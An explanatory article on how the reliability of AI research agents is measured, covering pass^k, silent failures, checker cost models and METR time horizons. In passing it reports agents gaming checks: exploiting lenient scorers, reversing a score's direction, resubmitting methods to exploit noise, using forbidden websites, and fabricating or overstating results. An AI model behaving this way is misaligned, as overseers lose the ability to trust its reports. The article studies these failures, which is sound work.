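# Reliability of AI Agents Doing Research Work: Why It Matters and How It Is Measured

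## What does it mean for a research agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. Research groups have built agents that propose hypotheses, run experiments, analyse data and draft papers. The same agent can complete a research task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model picks each piece of its text partly at random, and a different choice early on leads to different steps later. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set this randomness to zero wherever the model allowed it, but outcomes still changed between attempts. They attributed this to causes such as rounding in the hardware's arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers.

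Reliability is how far a user can count on an agent. A reliable agent repeats its successes, still works when its instructions or surroundings change slightly, signals when it may be wrong, and causes no serious harm when it fails. Most published test scores are average success rates, and an average doesn't show which of these properties an agent has.

### Replicating a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The agent receives each paper with a sheet of clarifications from its authors. It may browse the web, but it has to write all the code itself, including one script that runs every experiment. When the agent stops, the testers copy its files to a fresh machine and run the script there, which lets them distinguish numbers the code computed from numbers the agent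 typed in. A second language model then grades the output against a rubric that the testers wrote with one of the paper's authors. One of the papers is about forecasting which examples a language model will forget after an update. A line of its rubric requires that removing a certain term from the forecasting method lowers the method's average accuracy score in every set-up.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and scaffold together. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the result. In PaperBench, it is the grading model with its rubric; in other projects, it may be a person or a test program. The success rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks.

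An agent's success rate depends on how strictly its work is graded. PaperBench gives partial credit, so its score is the weighted share of rubric lines that the agent satisfied. *PRBench* (2026), a similar test on physics papers, reports both a partial-credit score and a stricter success rate. Its best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% with partial credit, but every agent's success rate was zero because none got all the way from reading a paper to correct numbers on any task. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave agents with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, eight runs at each replication task, and they still had plenty of room for improvement. It averaged the eight scores on each task. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but an agent that half-finishes every run has the same mean as one that alternates between perfect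 and worthless runs.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, distinguished it from reliability in their 2024 essay *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. They argued that a system that performs a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but not reliable at it. They added that the techniques that get a system to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

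Two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently. Suppose agents A and B both have a success rate of 60% on 10 replication tasks. Agent A always solves the same 6 tasks and never solves the other 4. Agent B solves each task with probability 0.6, and its runs are independent of one another.

Two other measures distinguish agents A and B. If each run of a task succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* runs succeed with probability *p*^*k*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that every run succeeds, averaged over tasks, and pass@k is the probability that at least one does, also averaged over tasks. For agent B, pass^5 is 0.6^5, or 7.8%, and pass@5 is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%. Agent A always succeeds on six tasks and always fails on four, so both measures stay at 60%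 for any number of runs.

| Runs per task (k) | Agent A: pass^k | Agent A: pass@k | Agent B: pass^k | Agent B: pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% | 7.8% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 0.6% | 99.99% |

Each task's success rate *p* has to be raised to the fifth power before averaging across tasks. Raising A's overall success rate to the fifth power would give 7.8% instead of 60%. No agent with a 60% overall success rate can have a pass^5 above A's or below B's, because *p*^5 is never larger than *p*, and the average of the fifth powers is smallest when every task has the same *p*.

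Agent B suits a user who can check results quickly. Suppose she wants working code for a paper's main experiment and needs only a few minutes to compare its output with the published numbers. If she runs B five times and keeps a run that matches, she gets working code on about 99% of tasks. With agent A, she would never get working code for four of her ten papers. If she couldn't check the results, B's 99% would be of little use, because she couldn't tell which of the five runs were right.

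Agent A suits a user who wants to rely on each result without checking it, provided the user knows which six tasks A can do and does the rest himself. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with 60% accuracy is far more manageable if it succeeds on a fixed set of tasks than if it succeeds unpredictably on all of them. Knowing what A can do is harder in research, because the next question is often one the agent hasn't been given before, and its record on ten old tasks is only a rough guide to how it will do on a new one.

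*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for agents, in a test where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Programmers already used pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. A customer gets only one conversation, so *τ-bench* uses pass^k to measure how often an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task. GPT-4o, a leading model then, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 2%. If it had behaved like agent A, pass^8 would have been 61%. So the model could nearly always do some tasks, while its success on many others was partly luck. Later work still uses the measure, including *CAST* (2026), on training agents to use tools over long tasks. Nobody knows *p* for a real agent,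 so testers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs.

### Four parts of reliability

Pass^k and pass@k both concern repeated runs under the same conditions, but users care about more than that. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start by describing a reliable coworker as someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. To make this measurable, the Princeton group looked at how industries with dangerous machinery treat reliability. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically, and nuclear regulators set response times for the computers in reactors. Nuclear engineers also model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends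 on severity, with a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The group drew four parts of reliability from these practices and called them consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way each time it runs under the same conditions. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) paired three coding agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, instructions, budget and type of machine. It scored each run by AUC, which measures how well a predictive model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, while the spread between the six pairings' averages was 0.0095. A researcher who compared two of these agents on one run each could easily have picked the worse one.

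Robustness is stable performance under changes that should not matter. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent is gathering information from several websites when a search service goes down and a page fails to load. A robust agent retries, turns to another search engine, and notes in its report that one source was unavailable. A brittle agent may mistake the error for a lack of results or make up the missing content. Robustness also covers changes in the wording of instructions. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents received the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate, while the researchers varied the framing of the prompt and the underlying model. The agents chose different regression methods, numbers of control variables and ways of calculating standard errors. The framing accounts for only some of these differences, because the models varied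 too.

An agent is predictable if its user can tell in advance, or at least from the agent's own signals, when it is likely to be wrong. This depends partly on calibration, the match between the agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If it is calibrated, about 80% of the results it is 80% sure of should hold up. But Agent A could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 60% confidence on all ten of its tasks, and its user still would not know which six results to accept. Its confidence also has to be higher on the tasks it gets right, a property that Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Research agents often give poor signals of when they are wrong. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test on open scientific problems, describes agents with no time limit and up to five retries that ran a few limited checks and took them as evidence that they had met much broader requirements. A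 scientist who planned to inspect only the doubtful runs would have had little basis for choosing them.

In this scheme, safety means only that the agent follows the rules it has been given and that its failures do limited damage. A success rate treats an unfinished plot, which takes the user an afternoon to fix, the same as overwriting the only copy of a laboratory's raw data, which may take a year to recover from. Breaking a rule is a safety failure even when it does no harm. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 PaperBench runs for use of websites they had put off limits, such as those hosting the authors' own code, found 10 cases, and gave those submissions zero. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their combined reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

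In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that nobody can yet calculate this for agents, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will meet, or which conditions a guarantee should cover. They offer their four-part scheme as a working set of measurements, which falls short of the guarantee an aircraft engineer would expect.

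They also answer the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. They reply that this is true of an agent that never fails, but current agents are far from that, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. In the blog post they guess that unattended, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before how an agent fails stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track for this. The objection that users sometimes want variety is harder to dismiss for research. An agent that proposes the same five hypotheses every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues let users drop or reweight any part that works against their purpose, so an agent's reliability depends partly on the job.

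### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that the agent presents as a success. When a program crashes, the user loses time but knows she has no result. After a silent failure, she has a number, a chart and perhaps a finished paper, and she may build on them.

Some silent failures start outside the model. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) describe a database that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and an agent that then reports on "the records" as if it had seen them all. They confirmed 91 failures of this general kind in 15 biology tools and traced 77 of them to the tools' programming interfaces or the software connecting those interfaces to the agent. They searched for suspected faults, so the count doesn't measure how common such failures are. They also noticed that the agent usually told its user about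 loud failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

Research is prone to silent failure because the right answer is often unknown in advance. In τ-bench, each task has only one correct final state of the shop's database, so a program can check the agent's result against it. A replication can be compared with the number in the original paper, but a new experiment has no such reference. If an agent reports that a new training method brings no improvement, the method may not work or the agent may have implemented it wrongly, and both cases can produce the same results.

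An astronomy test shows how a wrong answer can pass for a finding. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested a research system called CMBAgent by asking it to estimate, among other things, how fast the universe is expanding from the brightness of exploding stars. Those data cannot determine the expansion rate without an independent measure of distance, because a different rate fits equally well if the stars are intrinsically brighter or dimmer. A reliable agent would have to flag this. In stress tests of this kind, CMBAgent frequently produced physically inconsistent estimates and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The study's baseline model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Newer models may make this mistake less often, but the data will be just as ambiguous for them.

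Running the agent again does not always reveal an error. Agent A might give the same wrong answer five times on one of its four impossible tasks, and a user who took the agreement as confirmation would become more confident in that wrong answer. Reading the report carefully does not reliably catch errors either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data on the same question and often reached opposite conclusions. Independent AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78%. The reviewers found little to object to because many of the individual choices were defensible, but opposite answers to the same question cannot all be right. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found similar disagreement when AI agents repeated an earlier study of human analysts in finance. The agents did not settle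 on one best analysis, and a round of AI peer review did not remove the differences.

An agent's reliability has to be judged from the record of what it actually did. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) treats the agent's closing message as insufficient evidence of a replication and judges completion from the files and validation checks in its workspace. A checker also has to know what to look for in those files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates fabricated numbers, which no experiment produced, from misattributed ones, which an experiment did produce but which the agent reports for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Searching the logs will usually expose a fabricated number, but a misattributed number will appear there, so the checker has to trace it to the run it came from.

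## Which research tasks can tolerate an unreliable agent, and which cannot?

An agent that fails on seven runs out of ten can be worth using if someone can easily pick out the three good runs. Otherwise, it may do more harm than good. Whether a task can tolerate such an agent depends on how much each run costs, how much work it takes to check the results, how reliable the check is, and how much damage an undetected mistake would do.

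### A cost model

Suppose an agent gets a task right with probability *p* on each run, independently of its other runs. Each run costs *c*, and checking its result costs *v*. The checker accepts right results with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*. The user keeps running the agent until the checker accepts a result. If that result is wrong, she loses *L*.

A run produces a right result that the checker accepts with probability *pt*, and a wrong result that the checker accepts with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that a run ends in acceptance is therefore *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The average number of runs until the first acceptance is 1/*s*, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to price agents when both attempts and checks cost money. The share of accepted results that are right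 is *pt*/*s*.

Suppose an agent gets the right result in 30% of runs (*p* = 0.3) and a checker accepts 95% of right results (*t* = 0.95). If the checker also accepts 10% of wrong results (*f* = 0.1), the chance that a run produces an accepted result is *s* = 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355. The user needs 2.8 runs on average to get an accepted result, and about 80% of accepted results are right. If the checker accepts only 1% of wrong results (*f* = 0.01), *s* falls to 0.292. The user then needs 3.4 runs on average, and about 98% of accepted results are right.

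Her expected total cost is (*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*fL*)/*s*, which she can compare with the cost of a person doing the task. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts its research agents' model costs at roughly $4 an hour and its human researchers' pay at $150 an hour. At those rates, a five-hour run costs $20 and a half-hour check by a researcher costs $75. Suppose the researcher would take eight hours to do the task herself, at a cost of $1,200, and would always get it right. With *f* = 0.1, runs and checks cost about $268 per accepted result, so the agent is cheaper as long as an accepted error costs less than about $4,700. With *f* = 0.01, they cost about $325, and the limit rises to about $36,500.

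Stricter checks usually take longer, though. If the stricter check took two hours, runs and checks would cost almost $1,100, and the limit would fall back to about $4,300. The user pays for the check on every run, including those she throws away. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a compromise that uses a cheap check for some results and an expensive one for the others. Keeping both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections low can still require using the expensive check often.

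### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Retrying raises the chance of getting an accepted result, but not the chance that an accepted result is right. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that if the user gives up after *N* runs, her chance of ending with a right result is (*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*). The first factor, *pt*/*s*, is the share of accepted results that are right, and it doesn't depend on *N*. The second is the chance that the checker accepts anything within *N* runs, which climbs towards 1 as *N* grows.

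| Runs allowed | *f* = 0.1: checker accepts something | *f* = 0.1: user gets a right result | *f* = 0.01: checker accepts something | *f* = 0.01: user gets a right result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 28.5% | 29.2% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 58.7% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 88.8% | 71.3% | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 79.3% | 96.8% | 94.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 80.3% | 100% | 97.6% |

This agent's pass@10 is 97%, but a user with the weaker checker can never do better than about 80%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) showed this ceiling on coding tasks, where the checker is a set of tests, and argued that it applies in any field where the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. The gap can be much wider than in the table. Iyengar ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on a set of mathematics problems. With enough samples, at least one answer was right on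 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right on only about 43%.

In the model so far, every task is equally hard for the agent. When difficulty varies, retrying works less well because the agent completes most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, leaving mainly hard ones. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which the agent has a 90% chance of completing half of the tasks and a 10% chance of completing the others. After one attempt at each task, 90% of the unfinished tasks are hard ones. Retrying the unfinished tasks once raises the share completed only from 50% to 59%, and the cost per completed task rises from 2*c* to about 2.5*c*. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, a second attempt would raise the share completed to 75%, and the cost per completed task would stay at 2*c*.

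Huang then recalculated costs from recorded runs of a coding agent, OpenHands with GPT-5, on 500 software repairs. Allowing four attempts instead of one raised completion from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. That average hides the cost of the extra repairs from the fourth attempt, which was about $10 each, though this may still be cheap compared with a programmer's time.

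Results accepted on later runs also deserve more suspicion. With Huang's mix of easy and hard tasks and a checker with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.1, about 90% of the results accepted on the first run are right. The share drops to 72% on the second run and 57% on the third, because by then most of the remaining tasks are ones the agent can rarely do. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. The more samples a problem needed before the automatic checker accepted one, the more often the accepted answer was wrong.

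Checking twice would make a weak checker much more reliable if the two checks were independent, but they rarely are. Two independent checks with *f* = 0.1 would together let through only 1% of wrong results, and about 97% of the results that passed both would be right. But Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Majority voting lowered the share of accepted answers that were right on that test but not on a set of science questions, so a user has to measure her own checker before adding more votes. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a similar risk in economic theory, where one AI system proposes results and another tries to find flaws in them. A flawed lemma gets through if both systems accept it.

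### When only the best run counts

In some research tasks, such as speeding up a program or searching for a mathematical object with a certain property, the user needs one excellent result and can discard the rest. An erratic agent can be better than a steady one for these tasks.

Suppose a steady agent's attempts at a program make it 5% faster on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An erratic agent averages 3%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so many of its attempts make the program slower. Someone who can run only one attempt should choose the steady agent. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best of ten attempts is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or about 8% for the steady agent and 18% for the erratic one.

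*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a search of this kind, run on fourteen problems for about $180 in total model costs. In each round, agents spend up to about an hour improving an earlier solution, and a program they cannot alter scores the results. One search found a circuit that prepares a certain quantum state with 44 gates, as many as the best published circuit, but in 6 time steps instead of 8. An exact simulation confirmed that the circuit works. The run that produced each result usually cost between $0.60 and $4. These are one researcher's own recent claims, but he has published data and code for the quantum results, and others can easily test a circuit.

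More attempts also give agents more chances to find a flaw in the checker. Ganesan's agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within a single round. In another run, an agent wrote the scoring program itself and reversed the direction of the score, and none of the system's checks caught the error. Speeding up code carries a milder version of this risk. Timing a program is easy, but tests have to show that the faster version still does the same job. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of sampling many answers from a model, warned that such tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can pass wrong code.

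Variance hurts when each step relies on the accepted result of the step before. In a five-step project of this kind, if 80% of accepted results are right, all five are right only 33% of the time. If 98% are right, that rises to about 90%. A brilliant result at step two doesn't make up for a wrong one at step three, and there is often no score for picking the best version of an intermediate result.

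### Open problems with a proof checker

Formal mathematics tolerates failure about as well as any kind of research. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released a test of 68 conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each agent got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

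The agent had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. A separate tool called Comparator then rechecked the whole proof on a clean machine and confirmed that it proved exactly the given statement and assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Bugs in Lean are possible, but Epoch AI expects wrong acceptances to be exceedingly rare (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A more ordinary risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match the original problem. Volunteers had already written most of the statements, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that an AI system wrote for the test.

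A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, and four other models solved none. With *p* at 3%, *c* at $300, and *f* and *v* close to zero, the cost model gives about $10,000 per solved problem, which matches Adamczewski and Bloom's figure. The 66 failures used money and computing time, but nobody had to read them.

That price applies to trying a fresh list of similar problems. It does not mean that $10,000 spent on any one of them would probably solve it. Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets. Of the two conjectures Astra solved in the benchmark run, it solved one on all six attempts and the other on all four. It solved three more on some attempts but not others. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. This pattern is closer to Agent A, which always solves the same tasks, than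 to Agent B, which has the same chance on all of them. Reaching five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, while the benchmark run that produced the first two took about $20,000. Some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, but retrying clearly gave a poor return.

The strict checker can also fail an agent that has found a correct argument but runs out of money before writing it in Lean. In the cost model, this is a low *t*. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library did not yet contain one known theorem. So Astra's 3% may understate its mathematical ability, though it is a fair measure of what a user gets without hiring a mathematician to read proofs.

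The figure also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues gave agents a task whose results are harder to check. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train bad behaviours out of small language models. The ten behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model on one graphics processor, and used the score to plan the next attempt.

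No proof checker exists for good behaviour, so the team combined several weaker checks:

- Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks. The team combined them with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero.
- A method was out if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
- Monitoring models read the code before training and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model.
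- The team kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents, and also ran Petri, an automated audit that puts the model through difficult conversations.

The best method was the top scorer among roughly 150, and each score contained noise, so it was essential to check the methods on data the agents had not optimised for. Even if all 150 were equally good, the highest score would be more than 2.5 standard deviations of noise above their true level. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent exploited the noise by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. None of the 39 attempts produced a winning method.

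On the hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The methods the team took forward also did better in almost every comparison in the Petri audit, and their gains carried over to larger models. On the seven behaviours for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

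Hundreds of failed methods did little harm here, because each took few resources to try and automatic scoring ruled it out. It is still uncertain whether the benchmarks and the audit measure what matters. A method that makes a model behave well only in situations that resemble the tests would pass every check on the list, and this *f* is much harder to estimate than Lean's.

### Is a low hit rate enough for discovery?

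Some people argue that reliability hardly matters for discovery, because one important success outweighs any number of failures. The Erdős results support this view, since a correct proof remains correct however many attempts failed before it. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for resolving an important open problem.

But someone must still tell the hits from the misses, and this gets harder as hits become rarer. With a hit rate of 3% and *t* = 0.95, about 75% of the results a checker accepts are right if *f* = 0.01, but only 23% are right if *f* = 0.1. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, just 9% of accepted results are right even with *f* = 0.01. For 90% of accepted results to be right at a 3% hit rate, the checker can accept no more than about one in 300 wrong results. *NOVA* (2026) uses a more general model of discovery by AI and similarly concludes that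 the effort spent on checking each candidate has to rise as new valid findings grow scarce.

Outside formal proof, checking results often takes expert time. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which AI systems wrote ordinary mathematical proofs of ten research problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. That is feasible for 39 proofs, but at a 3% hit rate, referees would have to read more than 30 proofs for every correct one. In other sciences, the available evidence may also be too limited to settle whether a result is correct. Ganesan's agents also searched telescope data for unknown planets, which cost about $58 in model fees. They found one candidate, at a significance of about three standard deviations, and nobody has confirmed it.

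Even a formal proof requires some human judgement. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to confirm that each Lean statement matched the open problem and decide whether the result mattered. Ten months earlier, an OpenAI vice president had mistakenly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. A low hit rate is also hard to judge when the developer doesn't publish it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems but did not disclose their number or cost.

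The optimists are right that research can tolerate an unreliable agent in fields where an easy check almost never accepts a wrong result, and those fields already include some important work. In other fields, an agent with a low hit rate mostly shifts the work from finding results to checking them.

### Sorting research tasks

AI researchers made much the same point in 2024, when agents were far weaker. For *Automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI report, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about automating their work. The four who discussed reliability all said that people would have to inspect an unreliable system's work, which could cancel the benefit if inspection took long. One added that an agent may get a negative result only because it made a mistake. Owen concluded that debugging is easier to automate, partly because a fix is easier to verify, and that analysing results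 requires high reliability. Two of the four expected reliability to improve substantially within five years.

How well a task tolerates failure depends largely on the cost of checking, but also on whether the agent's actions can be undone. The cost model assumes that a wrong result does no damage until the checker accepts it. That holds for a proof or a draft, but not when the agent acts on the world during the run, because the damage comes before the check. If each wrong run does damage *D*, the expected total cost rises by (1 − *p*)*D*/*s*. With *p* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, there are about two damaging runs per accepted result. A stricter checker raises that number because each accepted result takes more runs.

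The table lists seven kinds of research task, roughly from most to least tolerant. The order is a matter of judgement, and individual projects will differ.

| Task | Checking a result | Cost of an accepted error | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Cheap: a program checks the proof, a person reads the statement | Low | Yes |
| Code speed-up | Cheap: timing and tests | Usually low: a bug that the tests missed | Yes, by restoring the old code |
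| Literature synthesis | Moderate for each cited claim, high for missing sources | Moderate: a badly informed plan | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Data analysis | High: an expert may have to redo the analysis | Moderate to high: others build on a false finding | Partly |
| Safety evaluation | High: nobody knows the right answer in advance | Very high: a developer releases a dangerous system | Often not |
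| Launching a large training run | Cheap for settings, but some faults show only during the run | High: weeks of computing | Only partly |
| Wet-laboratory work | Slow: someone has to repeat the experiment | High: lost samples, a false lead or an accident | Often not |

Literature synthesis falls between the tasks that can tolerate an unreliable agent and those that cannot, because some of its errors are easier to catch than others. A reader can open a cited paper to see whether it supports the claim, but she has to do her own search to find a paper the agent missed. In data analysis, reading the report alone is a check with a high *f*. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, for example, conflicting reports passed review.

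Safety evaluation is especially vulnerable to false reassurance. An agent may report that a new model can't help someone attack computer networks only because it tested the model badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could produce a convincing case for a system's safety that contains critical, unnoticed errors, leaving developers confident in a system that they had failed to make safe. Chen and colleagues' agents also did safety research, but on behaviours that benchmarks already measured, so two projects in the same field can belong at opposite ends of the table.

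Some training runs and laboratory experiments use too many resources to repeat. If an agent chooses the wrong settings for a month-long training run, there may be no budget left for a second attempt. A failed experiment may use up an irreplaceable tissue sample.

Laboratories can often separate the steps of a task that they can undo from those they can't. According to Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, tools that write research reports have proved more useful than agents that shop online, because a report is only text, while a purchase is a costly action. Similarly, an agent can draft the settings for a training run many times and try them on small models, while a person decides when to start the full run. In a wet laboratory, an agent can write and simulate a protocol before anyone uses physical samples.

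## How quickly does success fall as research tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. It gets through 10 steps without an error 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

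Compounding also means that a small gain in accuracy per step lets the agent finish much longer tasks. At 99% per step, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9% that rises to 693 steps. Someone who tested it only on single steps would see an improvement of less than one percentage point and might think that progress had stalled.

Steps are an awkward unit for research, though, because one agent may write a data-cleaning script in a single step while another takes forty small edits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, but it may finish them much sooner.

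### The half-life model

The simplest way to model how the risk of failure compounds over longer tasks is to assume a constant hazard. The hazard is the chance that an agent that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next minute of the task, measured by the time a human would take. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two.

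If the hazard is constant, an agent's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is also its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task and a 12.5% chance of completing a three-day task.

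Under this model, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is *h* × ln(*q*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If an agent's 50% horizon is five hours, its 80% horizon is about an hour and a half and its 99% horizon is a little over four minutes.

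Ord thought the good fit suggested that tasks are chains of subtasks and that failing any one of them ruins the whole, which would make success fall exponentially with length. It would also mean that the agents of that time rarely recovered from their mistakes. The people who attempted METR's tasks did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. People may be better than agents at repairing earlier errors, but Ord also pointed out that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

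### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's original method, which used 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a financial backtesting program to run much faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

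To get these times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. It used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Agents then attempted the same tasks, usually several times each, and a program scored every run. For each agent, METR fitted a logistic curve to the results:

*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^*b*. METR gives less weight to each task from a large group of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

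A horizon depends on whose working time METR uses. In an experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a newcomer five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. Horizons also depend on how METR scores runs in which an agent cheated.

The other weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Only 14 tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) increased this to 31, out of 228 tasks in total, in its Time Horizon 1.1 release, but estimates for the best models remained very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left that could show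 where it would start to fail.

### Does one half-life fit the data?

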